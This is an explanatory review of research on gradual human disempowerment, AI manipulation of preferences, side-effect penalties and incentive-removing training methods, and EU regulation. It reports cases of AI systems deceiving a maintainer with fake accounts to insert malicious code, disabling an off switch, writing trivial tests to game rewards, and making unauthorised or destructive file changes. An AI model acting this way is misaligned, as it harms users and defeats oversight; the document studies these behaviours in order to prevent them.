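Kulveit and colleagues cite measurements showing that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy and that labour's share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. They then forecast what would happen if labour's share collapsed, distinguishing a relative loss of human influence from an absolute one. In a relative loss, workers can become richer while directing a much smaller share of the economy. For example, if workers earn 60 of the 100 units an economy produces, and output then grows tenfold while their share falls to 10%, they earn 100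 units. In an absolute loss, people struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

Important work could drift away from what people want even before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that workers will probably compete first with teams of people and AI assistants. The drift could happen if those teams do better than people working alone but their work reflects human values less well.

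Kulveit and colleagues give a small cultural example that has already happened. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies now adopt a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. This resembles ecological inheritance, because one system changed the material from which its successors learned. The harm was minor, and there is no evidence that training favoured Sydney because it would spread.

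### Oil states and kings

The main historical comparison is with countries that depend on oil revenue. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, argues that states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman have little incentive to look after their citizens because they don't depend on their labour, and that most of those citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries whose governments spend heavily on their citizens. But they are not democracies, so they fit the relative version of the forecast better than the absolute one. Norway has both oil wealth and a strong democracy, which it established before it found oil. The comparison suggests that a state's independence from its citizens' labour is dangerous mainly where citizens already have little power.

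Supporters of the argument also point to the British monarchy. The tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it, and people might end up with the same kind of formal authority over AI. Critics reply that English kings lost their power through open conflict, not through a drift that nobody noticed. Parliament's side executed Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost his throne in a revolution.

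### Would people let it happen?

One reply is that people could own the machines. Shareholders would receive profits in place of wages, and AI advisers could invest on their behalf. Something else would then have to go wrong for everyone to lose influence, not just people without capital. For example, AI systems might ignore their owners. These critics worry more that a small group will end up with most of the power. Defenders of the original argument answer that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. People who live on dividends would have no wage to fall back on if they lost their shares, unlike workers who lose their savings.

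*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical post, guesses that this kind of outcome is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI is aligned, meaning it acts as people want. Humans are often selfish or incompetent, and a better decision-maker working for them could give them more control over what happens to them.

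Großmann's answer to arguments of this kind is that agents can each be aligned without the group being aligned. The assistants that flooded the office were all aligned with their users. In one experiment he cites, organisations of several AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He acknowledges that none of the studies he discusses shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The flooded office is a stronger example, because the problem would remain even if every assistant were perfectly aligned. But an office can limit submissions or hire more staff, so the example doesn't show that the damage would be permanent.

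In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the forecast describes a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The forecast includes feedback that makes each problem worse but leaves out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest, political conflict or a change in public attitudes. People also respond to what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A widely believed forecast of disempowerment could instead provoke the resistance that prevents it, making it a self-negating prediction like the report of a clear road.

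Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance would be hard to organise because losing influence in one system weakens people's ability to defend themselves in the others. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect people to resist, but not to expect them to succeed. Neither side can yet reliably quantify the outcome.

Organisations can already measure some of the dependence behind the forecast. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the legal right and the technical means to switch off an AI system, yet find this increasingly difficult because it has no workable alternative. Organisations can avoid this by keeping independent backup systems, staff expertise and tested plans for switching over, which can make an interruption less disruptive. A hospital that schedules its operations with AI could test its dependence by having staff do the scheduling for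 a day, and could repeat the exercise each year to see whether it was getting harder.

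## When does influence over people or institutions become unwanted?

Asking a person whether an influence was unwanted is unreliable if the influence changed the preferences she uses to judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. If the assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, its best policy may be to soothe her worries about her health instead of helping her eat well. Alice would end up content, but at the time of her first request she would have been horrified by this outcome.

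### Preferences as part of the model

RL usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, in which each action moves the world to a new state and one fixed reward function scores every move. Carroll, Foote and colleagues let the reward function change too. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ (theta), the possible cognitive states of the person, which include her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she judges events
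- A, the actions open to the AI system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that the person would give that step if she were in cognitive state θ

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which can also score steps that happen while the person is in a different state. For example, a sober person can judge what she does when drunk.

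In the simplest example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his ordinary views.

| | Judged by ordinary Bob | Judged by Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| One step of doing nothing | 10 | −100 |
| One step of showing conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Over five steps, Bob would give a score of 50 to a system that always does nothing and −500 to one that always shows him conspiracy theories. If he were a conspiracy theorist, he would give −500 to the system that does nothing and 500 to the other. No policy is best by both sets of scores, so the system's designer has to decide which set to use.

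### Eight ways to choose

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight criteria. Here they are for Bob, who starts with his ordinary views.

| Whose judgement counts | Best policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Show conspiracy theories | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| Bob at the end | Show conspiracy theories | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Bob at the start | Do nothing | Can lock in whatever views he starts with |
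| Bob as he would have been without the system | Do nothing | Can still push people into lives they come to hate |
| Bob at each moment, using only policies that leave his preferences on their natural course | Do nothing | Forbids teaching or therapy that changes him for the better |
| Bob now, counting only the next step | Do nothing, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist | Rewards clickbait, which attracts people now and disappoints them later |
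| One version of Bob, chosen in advance | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose |
| Every version of Bob that he could become | Do nothing | Often permits nothing else |

An RL recommender that maximizes a user's total clicks roughly follows the first criterion. Showing Bob conspiracy theories loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later one. Over three steps that totals 100, against 30 for doing nothing, and over five steps it totals 300, against 50. The researchers proved a more general result for a simple class of these models, in which a person can move from one set of preferences to another but not back. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it, then causing the change is the better policy over a long enough horizon.

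Under the second criterion, influencing Bob scores higher than not influencing him, 100 to 10, even over a single step. Training a chatbot on ratings that people give after reading its replies is similar, because a reply can get a good rating by winning the reader over with flattery.

The third criterion protects Bob only because he starts with ordinary views. If he started as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy under this criterion would keep him one and draw him back in if he drifted away.

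The last criterion permits a policy only if every version of Bob thinks it at least as good as doing nothing. Ordinary Bob loses 110 each time the system shows him a conspiracy theory instead of doing nothing, so only inaction passes. Inaction always passes by definition, even though the conspiracy-theorist Bob would hate it, so the rule favours whatever would happen without the system.

That caution seems right for Bob, but the researchers also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the sofa. A personal-training program can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudges now, but she will once she has more energy. Many people would leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but her numbers are the same as his, so a formula that uses only these numbers must treat them the same way.

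Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept that their model leaves out the facts that distinguish the two cases, such as that exercise is healthy and the conspiracy theories are presumably false. But they argue that including everything morally relevant would be very hard in practice, especially for a system that can influence people in many different ways.

### Asking people before and after

Philosophers have faced the same problem in debating nudges. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options, as when a cafeteria lists its healthier dishes first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it steers would judge themselves better off afterwards if they had full information and time to reflect.

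*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) explains how this test fails when a nudge changes someone's values. Suppose a man would rather not have children, but the government nudges him into adopting. He grows to love the child so much that he is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test, but only because it changed what he values.

Asking him beforehand as well would rule this nudge out, but Pettigrew has a counterexample to that version too. A woman values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If she adopts, she will come to value these lives at only 12 and 8. She prefers parenthood at both times, so a nudge to adopt passes this test. It also passes the strictest of the eight criteria, which forbids nudging Diana to exercise. Yet the nudge takes her from a life she would have valued at 120 to one she values at 12. The example assumes that her numbers before and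 after are on the same scale, which some philosophers dispute.

Pettigrew suggests weighting the judgements of a person's present and future selves. If the woman's present self gets three-quarters of the weight, parenthood is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12, or 99. That is less than 120, so the nudge is illegitimate.

The same weights give a more surprising answer for the man. He now values parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 12, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. The weighted value of parenthood is 38, so Pettigrew concludes that the government may nudge him. The answer would change only if his future self's values received less than a thirtieth of the total weight.

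A system that can affect how strongly people feel could exploit this. With the same weights, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist scores −250 over five steps, compared with 50 for leaving him alone. But if the system also made him ten times as enthusiastic, the score would be 875. Pettigrew allows people to give no weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. That might exclude the new Bob, but it requires a moral judgement that can't be derived from the arithmetic.

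Full information and reflection may not settle whether influence is unwanted either. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that people often have no stable ranking of their options that reflection could uncover. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the test gives no unique answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy with their choice either way.

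### Comparing with life without the system

Another standard compares a person's preferences with what they would have been if the system had not existed. The penalty that kept simulated users close to "safe shifts" relied partly on this comparison. Unlike a rule that favours a person's starting preferences, this standard allows changes that would have happened anyway.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) points out that the comparison involves hidden moral choices. For a social media feed, "without the system" could mean random posts, chronological posts, a competitor's feed or no social media at all. A user might also naturally become more polarised without the system, in which case a feed that moderated her views would fail the test.

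A policy chosen according to someone's natural preferences can still change those preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. Left alone, he keeps this ambition but never starts writing. An assistant that serves the ambition would push him to write poetry, which he would come to dislike.

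These objections are serious if the comparison is meant to decide which influences are wrong, but less so if it only identifies influences that someone should examine. It is particularly useful for detecting stabilisation, which asking people for their views before and after can miss. If a system has stopped someone's views from changing, she may give the same answers both times, and only a comparison with what would otherwise have happened can reveal the influence.

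### What people want to want

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that cause and effect alone cannot show whether a change in a user's preferences is welcome. A recommender would also have to know the user's meta-preferences, which are her preferences about her own preferences. For example, she might enjoy a film and wish she didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about herself.

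People also have preferences about how their tastes develop. Ashton and Franklin give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that gradually changed this would help that person, even though the new tastes would differ from the original ones and probably from those the person would have developed otherwise. People may also care about the method, and accept a cookery course but not a secret campaign to change their tastes. The two researchers suggest asking for consent in advance, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content.

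The main objection is that a system could change a user's meta-preferences first, and then change their preferences with their approval. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this and say nobody knows how easy it would be. They reply that meta-preferences are at least more stable than preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change both.

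A system could also record people's wishes before it has had a chance to influence them. But Alice stated her wishes in advance and later changed her mind. An assistant that holds her to her first request might be ignoring a sincere change, while one that drops the request gives her no protection from influence. *Who's in Charge?* faces a similar difficulty, because it looks for conversations in which a chatbot changes users' moral judgements in ways that don't reflect their "authentic values", which requires knowing which values are authentic.

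The cause of a change in someone's preferences may help show whether the influence behind it was unwanted. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that a system should follow legitimate changes in people's moral preferences but perhaps ignore illegitimate ones, and that it must understand what caused the changes to tell them apart. If Alice changed her mind after talking to her doctor, her new request deserves more weight than if she changed it because her assistant had spent weeks soothing her worries.

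### When influence is manipulation

Theories of manipulation are mostly about how an influence works. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems in terms of four features:

- Incentive: influencing people increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: the system acts as if it were reasoning or planning about how the influence serves an objective.
- Covertness: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
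- Harm: the influence leaves people worse off.

They don't combine these into a single definition, because each has problems. An incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation, since a system may never learn to act on the incentive, and an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance.

Requiring intent would exclude such accidents, but some people object that software has no intentions. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) replies that we can attribute intent to a system from its designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects. The last is closer to negligence than to intent. The experiments that rule out by-products can also help establish intent.

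Carroll, Chan and colleagues use covertness to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, which the person knows about and accepts, and coercion, which she knows about but doesn't accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a counterexample in which a teenager nags a parent for a new phone. People commonly call nagging manipulative, though nothing about it is hidden. Some philosophers answer that manipulators need only hide their intentions, but this teenager's intentions are obvious. Others define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, which covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation.

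Harm is hard to define without taking sides. If a form registers people as organ donors unless they opt out, far more people end up registered than if they had to opt in, partly through inertia, and many would call this a benefit. Some researchers avoid the question by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. But that would include a program that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn, even though the program is useful only because it influences them.

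Another approach is to judge influence by its effect on people's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that subverts reasoning, in contrast to rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. A graphic picture on a cigarette packet is hard to classify this way, because it may work on people's emotions without telling them anything new, yet it isn't obviously manipulative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence.

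A feed has to put something first, but that does not justify choosing the order that best changes its users. A company might argue that some influence is unavoidable, as defenders of nudges do about a surgeon, who has to describe an operation as having either a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this argument with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a crowded train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

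### Influence over institutions

The standards so far mostly concern what happens in one person's mind. A company or an AI system can also change an institution without altering anyone's preferences, for example by taking over its decisions. Political philosophy offers four standards for judging this kind of influence:

- Authorisation: whoever makes the decisions has the right to make them.
- Accountability: someone has to answer for the decisions and can lose the power to make them.
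- Contestability: the people affected can challenge a decision through a recognised procedure.
- Reversibility: the institution can return to how it was.

Good results do not give an agent the authority to make decisions. If a program starts allocating a town's school places without the council's approval, it is still unauthorised even if parents get their first choice more often than before. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns against mistaking performance for authorisation in such cases. It extends this warning to search engines and social media, which the philosopher Seth Lazar calls "automatic authorities" because they help determine what people can know, what they can have and what their options are.

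*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) makes a similar argument about contestability. It argues that a decision an AI system imposed without due process would be illegitimate, even if the system had foreseen every consequence and decided correctly. On this view, the right to challenge a decision limits what a system may do, even when bypassing that right would be more efficient.

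The difficulty with Alice arises again if legitimacy depends on what people believe. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* defines it as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that its use is rightful. A system that chose those people's news could help create that belief. The other three standards are harder to satisfy this way because they depend partly on facts that public opinion does not change, such as whether anyone ever wins an appeal. A formal right to complain may still achieve little. In the European case about Google's price-comparison service, seven years passed between the fine and the final court ruling, long enough for a rival to go out of business.

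Requiring reversibility has the opposite problem, since it can protect bad institutions from lasting reform. The campaigners who won the vote for women did not want it to be easy to take away again. A partial answer is to set stricter standards for greater influence. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes this for AI systems that shape preferences, with requirements for disclosure, contestability, reversibility and people's considered endorsement that become stronger as the systems' influence grows. By the same reasoning, a change that is hard to reverse may be acceptable if it has much stronger authorisation than an easily reversed one would need.

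### Five cases

The standards can be compared on five cases. All except the teacher case are adapted from experiments or incidents involving AI. The trail here runs through a neighbour's crops instead of an empty grid, where it would affect nobody, and the game partner is a human driver instead of a simulated one.

| Case | Would the person approve before and after? | Did her preferences or habits leave their natural course? | Did she want them to change this way? | Is it manipulative? | Does it meet the standards for institutions? |
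|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trail through a neighbour's crops | No | No | Does not arise | No | No permission, but the crops can grow back |
| A teacher the student has chosen | Usually | Yes | Yes | Not if the teaching is open and honest | Mostly, though learning is hard to undo |
| A driver whose habits another car keeps steady | Perhaps, if the arrangement is fair | Yes, they stopped changing | Unknown | Possibly, if the driver is unaware of it | No clear authorisation, but probably easy to undo |
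| A feed that shifts political views | Unknown | Yes, compared with a chronological feed | Unknown | Partly covert, with no evidence of intent | Users can turn it off, but some effects last |
| An agent that pressures a software maintainer | No | No | Does not arise | Yes, though the attempt failed | No, it tried to subvert the review |

The standards' results differ least in the maintainer's case. Mythos 5 used fake accounts to get malicious code past him without authority to do so. This doesn't violate the two standards based on changes in preferences, because Mythos 5 was trying to mislead him about the code, not to change what he wanted. Those standards also don't cover the harm to the neighbour, who wants her crops as much as ever. A developer who penalised a system only for shifting people's preferences would therefore leave it free to deceive them or damage their property.

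The teacher fails only the comparison with the natural course, which supports using that comparison to flag cases for a closer look. School is harder to justify than a class the student has chosen. A bored child may object to a lesson now and be grateful for it in twenty years, which is the kind of later approval that seemed worthless in Bob's case. The two cases differ partly in how the approval comes about, since a good teacher gives reasons that pupils can question and later reject, and partly in the authority that parents and the law give to schools.

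The example of the driver shows why it matters which habit an agent makes permanent. A convention that prevents collisions may suit both drivers. But if it always leaves the same driver stuck in the slow lane, she has a reason to object, even though her driving hasn't changed since the first day.

The standards differ most on the feed. Turning on X's algorithm shifted some political views compared with staying on the chronological feed, but turning it off had no detectable effect, so the comparison with a baseline depends on which feed the user starts with. We also don't know what users would have accepted. Researchers could ask people who are about to join whether they would mind a feed that shifted their views this much, and ask them again some months later. Their answers would help to show whether the feed had wronged them. But a shift in many people's political views can change who governs,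 which would also affect voters who have never used the feed and whom nobody asked.

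## What can designers and regulators do to limit it?

A designer who rewards a robot for delivering parcels can't list everything the robot should leave alone. Researchers therefore looked for a general penalty on side effects, which would protect a vase or a filing cabinet even if the designer hadn't listed it.

### A penalty for side effects

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward at every step:

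total reward = task reward − β × d(s; s′)

Here s is the current state, and s′ is a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The weight β sets how much the penalty counts, and d measures how far the agent has moved the world from the baseline. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max[R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0]

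R(s; x) is 1 if the agent is already at x, 0 if it can never get there, and otherwise lower the more steps it needs. Suppose a world has 100 states and breaking a vase puts 20 of them out of reach. If we ignore travel time, the penalty is 0.2β, and it rises to 0.35β if breaking a second vase rules out another 15. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so it gave the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred.

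In one gridworld, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and the agent can later push it back. Agents with no penalty took the short route. So did agents penalized using the older measure, because moving the box in either direction made the exact starting arrangement of agent and box unreachable. Agents with the relative reachability penalty took the longer route.

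Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random. It then penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the task reward, ∅ stands for doing nothing, and Qᵢ is the return the agent could get on extra goal i after the action. Suppose three extra goals are worth 4, 3 and 3 if the agent does nothing. Pushing the box into the corner makes them worth 4, 1 and 0, a total change of 5 out of 10. Pushing it to the right makes them worth 4, 3 and 2.5, a total change of 0.5. With λ at 0.67, the researchers' default, the penalties are about 0.34 and 0.03.

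The extra goals don't have to involve boxes. Five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect, probably because a stuck box gets in the way of many different goals. The weight, λ, matters more than the choice of goals. In these gridworlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the attempt, which reduced the value of every extra goal to zero. Finishing therefore earned the agent a total of 1 − λ, and it never finished when λ was above 1.

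AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. It would penalise both the weld and the catch on the machine that slips between three settings, while relative reachability would penalise only the weld. Counting gains helps keep an agent under control, because an agent that disables its off switch becomes able to do more. When Krakovna and colleagues used inaction as the baseline, agents whose penalty counted only losses disabled the switch, but agents whose penalty counted any difference left it alone.

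### Results in a larger world

These gridworlds had few states, and little happened in them. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) offered a harder test and judged that both penalties needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread.

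Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained AUP agents in SafeLife with a single extra goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. The agents earned reward for building or removing certain cells. The side-effect score measured how much they disturbed green cells, which the reward ignored.

| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
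|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while yellow cells keep appearing | 111% | 39% |

AUP's benefit varied across runs and tasks. In separate runs on the first task, AUP left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. A cruder penalty, based on how many cells differed from the start, prevented more side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks. But in the fourth, where cells changed by themselves, agents with the cruder penalty usually earned no reward. AUP agents also stopped moving when the researchers set λ too high.

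### When a penalty blocks the wrong change

A penalty on change can give an agent a new reason to control its surroundings, because it may be penalised for changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated sushi restaurant where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The agent only had to reach a goal square, and without a penalty it usually left the dish alone. When the researchers penalised differences from the starting state, using either relative reachability or AUP's measure, the agent took the dish off the belt so that the customer couldn't eat it.

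Comparing the world with what would have happened without the agent solves this problem, since the customer would have eaten anyway, but it can lead the agent to undo its own work. In a second test world, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a belt. With several versions of the penalty, it rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent. A "stepwise" baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, prevented both kinds of behaviour in these tests.

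*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains how the stepwise baseline can fail too. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent receives the whole penalty when it opens the door, so it has no reason to close the door afterwards. Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If a car would crash without steering, almost anything the agent driving it does looks harmless in comparison.

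Another difficulty is that AUP can penalise useful changes. It would penalise building a footbridge, for example, because the bridge lets people, and the robot that builds it, reach new places. Designers can lower λ until the bridge is worth building, but that also reduces the penalty for damaging the riverbank. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a penalty needs some notion of which effects are good or bad, even though the method's appeal was that it seemed to avoid that judgement.

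### Language models and permission

More recent work on side effects often concerns language-model agents that can send emails and edit files. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to such agents. It replaces the extra goals with scores from other evaluators, such as weaker models, and adjusts the penalty's weight during use.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines side effects as changes the user did not authorise, whatever their size. It gave 11 language models 201 office tasks, such as forwarding Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when she had sent two with that subject. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. In a smaller test with three models, a policy of asking for confirmation cut these changes by 52% to 71%, but it also lowered task completion by 13 to 17 percentage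 points.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on ordinary requests. One user wanted a script that appended one file's contents to another and could run repeatedly without duplicating them. The agent made the script empty the source file after copying it. Emptying the file is environment shaping because the lasting change makes later runs succeed, and it destroys the contents of a file the user never asked to alter. The agents completed 95% of the benchmark's tasks, but only 37% without the harm the researchers were checking for. These figures don't show how often such harm occurs in normal use, because the researchers designed the tasks to bring it out and kept only those where it had already occurred.

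Software outside the model can impose limits as well. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes one guard that blocks hard-to-reverse actions and another that gives each action only the access it needs. Leaving restraint to the model is riskier. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether models will spend extra fuel to avoid driving over animals, and every model hit wild animals more often than farm animals.

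### Removing the reward for influence

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to let an agent's surroundings change while stopping the agent from gaining by changing certain parts of them. The paper calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The designer draws a diagram of causes and effects, marks the delicate part, and removes the arrows through which the agent influences it. Training then counts only the reward that the agent earns by other routes. Because no path is left through the delicate part, the rule that Everitt and colleagues proved implies that the agent has no instrumental control incentive there.

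In one worked example, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path beside a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1 point | 1 point |
| Take the short path | Blocked | 10 points |
| Push the person into the river | 0 points, and the path is clear | – |

An ordinary agent pushes the person in, takes the short path and earns 10 points. Under the path-specific objective, training scores each plan as if the person will stay where they are now. The short path counts as blocked even if the agent pushes them, so pushing brings no benefit. The agent takes the long path and earns 1 point. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. An agent that acted at random a tenth of the time averaged 1.43 points, because it sometimes pushed the person in by accident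 and then used the clear path.

The same method would remove a recommender's reward for changing the preferences of the user who clicks more on extreme items after seeing ten of them. If training holds her starting preferences fixed, 100 extreme items count as 30 clicks instead of 75, so the recommender scores higher by showing ordinary items, which get 50. But a user who preferred extreme items from the start would still get them, and they would still change her, even though the recommender had no incentive to influence her.

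Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that the method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that an agent that isn't trying to change it is unlikely to do harm. They tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where users' interests aren't stable in this sense. The method reduced the drift in those interests, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time, while context swapping eventually increased it. But even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more.

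The method also requires a lot of knowledge, because designers have to draw the diagram correctly, decide what is delicate, and estimate how it would have developed by default. Experiments alone can't isolate the influence along one path when effects occur over several steps, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

### Shortening the horizon

A designer who can't say which parts of the world are delicate could stop rewarding the agent for any later effects of its actions. Such an agent would normally be bad at long tasks, so *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) adds to the immediate reward an overseer's judgement of how useful each action will be later. The overseer must give this approval without seeing what the action led to. The paper proves that, when the agent chooses an action, it has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it can still have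 an incentive to influence the approval.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary RL, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. With MONA, it got no extra reward for writing tests that made the program easier to write. It earned less training reward but did much better on hidden, higher-quality tests.

MONA doesn't prevent flattery, which can win approval in a single step. It can also stop the agent from learning good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. An overseer who had never thought of riding a box in hide-and-seek might not have approved the first move towards it. In early 2025, more than a year before the Mythos 5 incident, the researchers considered the risks from existing systems limited and so did not recommend MONA for them.

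### Comparing the remedies

Carroll and colleagues tested a preference-shift penalty on simulated users. It is a side-effect penalty for changes to one part of the environment, the users' preferences. The table compares it with the other training methods.

| Remedy | What designers need to know | Cost in tests | By-product | Habit | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General side-effect penalty | A safe baseline and how actions affect later options | Varied from lower to higher reward; too much weight stops the agent | Yes, if measured | Yes, if the penalty exceeds the gain | Same as for habit |
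| Preference-shift penalty | How users choose, how their preferences change and which shifts are safe | About 30% of engagement | Yes, for preferences | Yes, for preferences | Yes, for preferences |
| Path-specific objective | Causes and effects, what is delicate and how it would develop by default | Little accuracy and under 15% more training time | No | Yes, for delicate parts | Only if the plan serves the training objective |
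| Short horizon with approval | Which actions will be useful later | Strategies the overseer can't recognise | No | Yes, if it needs several steps | Only if the plan serves the training objective |

No experiment has tested all four methods on the same task, so their drawbacks can't be compared directly. The penalty reduced even the preference shifts that Carroll and colleagues' short-sighted recommender caused as a by-product, whereas a path-specific objective would have had no incentive to remove in that case. But unlike the penalty, a path-specific objective gives an agent no reason to keep people's preferences from changing.

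Models' plans to reshape their surroundings are harder to prevent through training rewards because a model may have learned to make such plans outside that training. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA stops RL from encouraging these strategies but can't guarantee that a model won't use them. For agents that already know how to manipulate people, limits on what they can do and clear prohibitions matter more. One such prohibition stopped most of Mythos 5's attacks in replays.

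### Two European laws

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if three further conditions hold:

- The technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- It causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

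The ban applies whether the distortion is the technique's aim or only its effect, so regulators don't have to prove that a company intended it. A separate clause bans systems that harmfully exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and since August 2025 the law has allowed fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement, but several countries missed the deadline for appointing them. A feed that shifts average political views slightly would probably fall outside the first ban, because regulators would struggle to show that it impaired people's decisions or caused significant harm.

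Article 38 of the Digital Services Act gives users a choice instead. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one option for each recommender system that is not based on profiling. Profiling means automatically analysing personal data to assess or predict things such as a person's interests. The duty has applied to the first group of platforms since August 2023, and the European Commission can fine companies up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking it. In October 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against the shopping platform Temu, partly over this duty.

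Courts can enforce the duty too. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram made the option hard to find and did not save users' choice of it. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to keep it on once a user had selected it. Meta said it would appeal.

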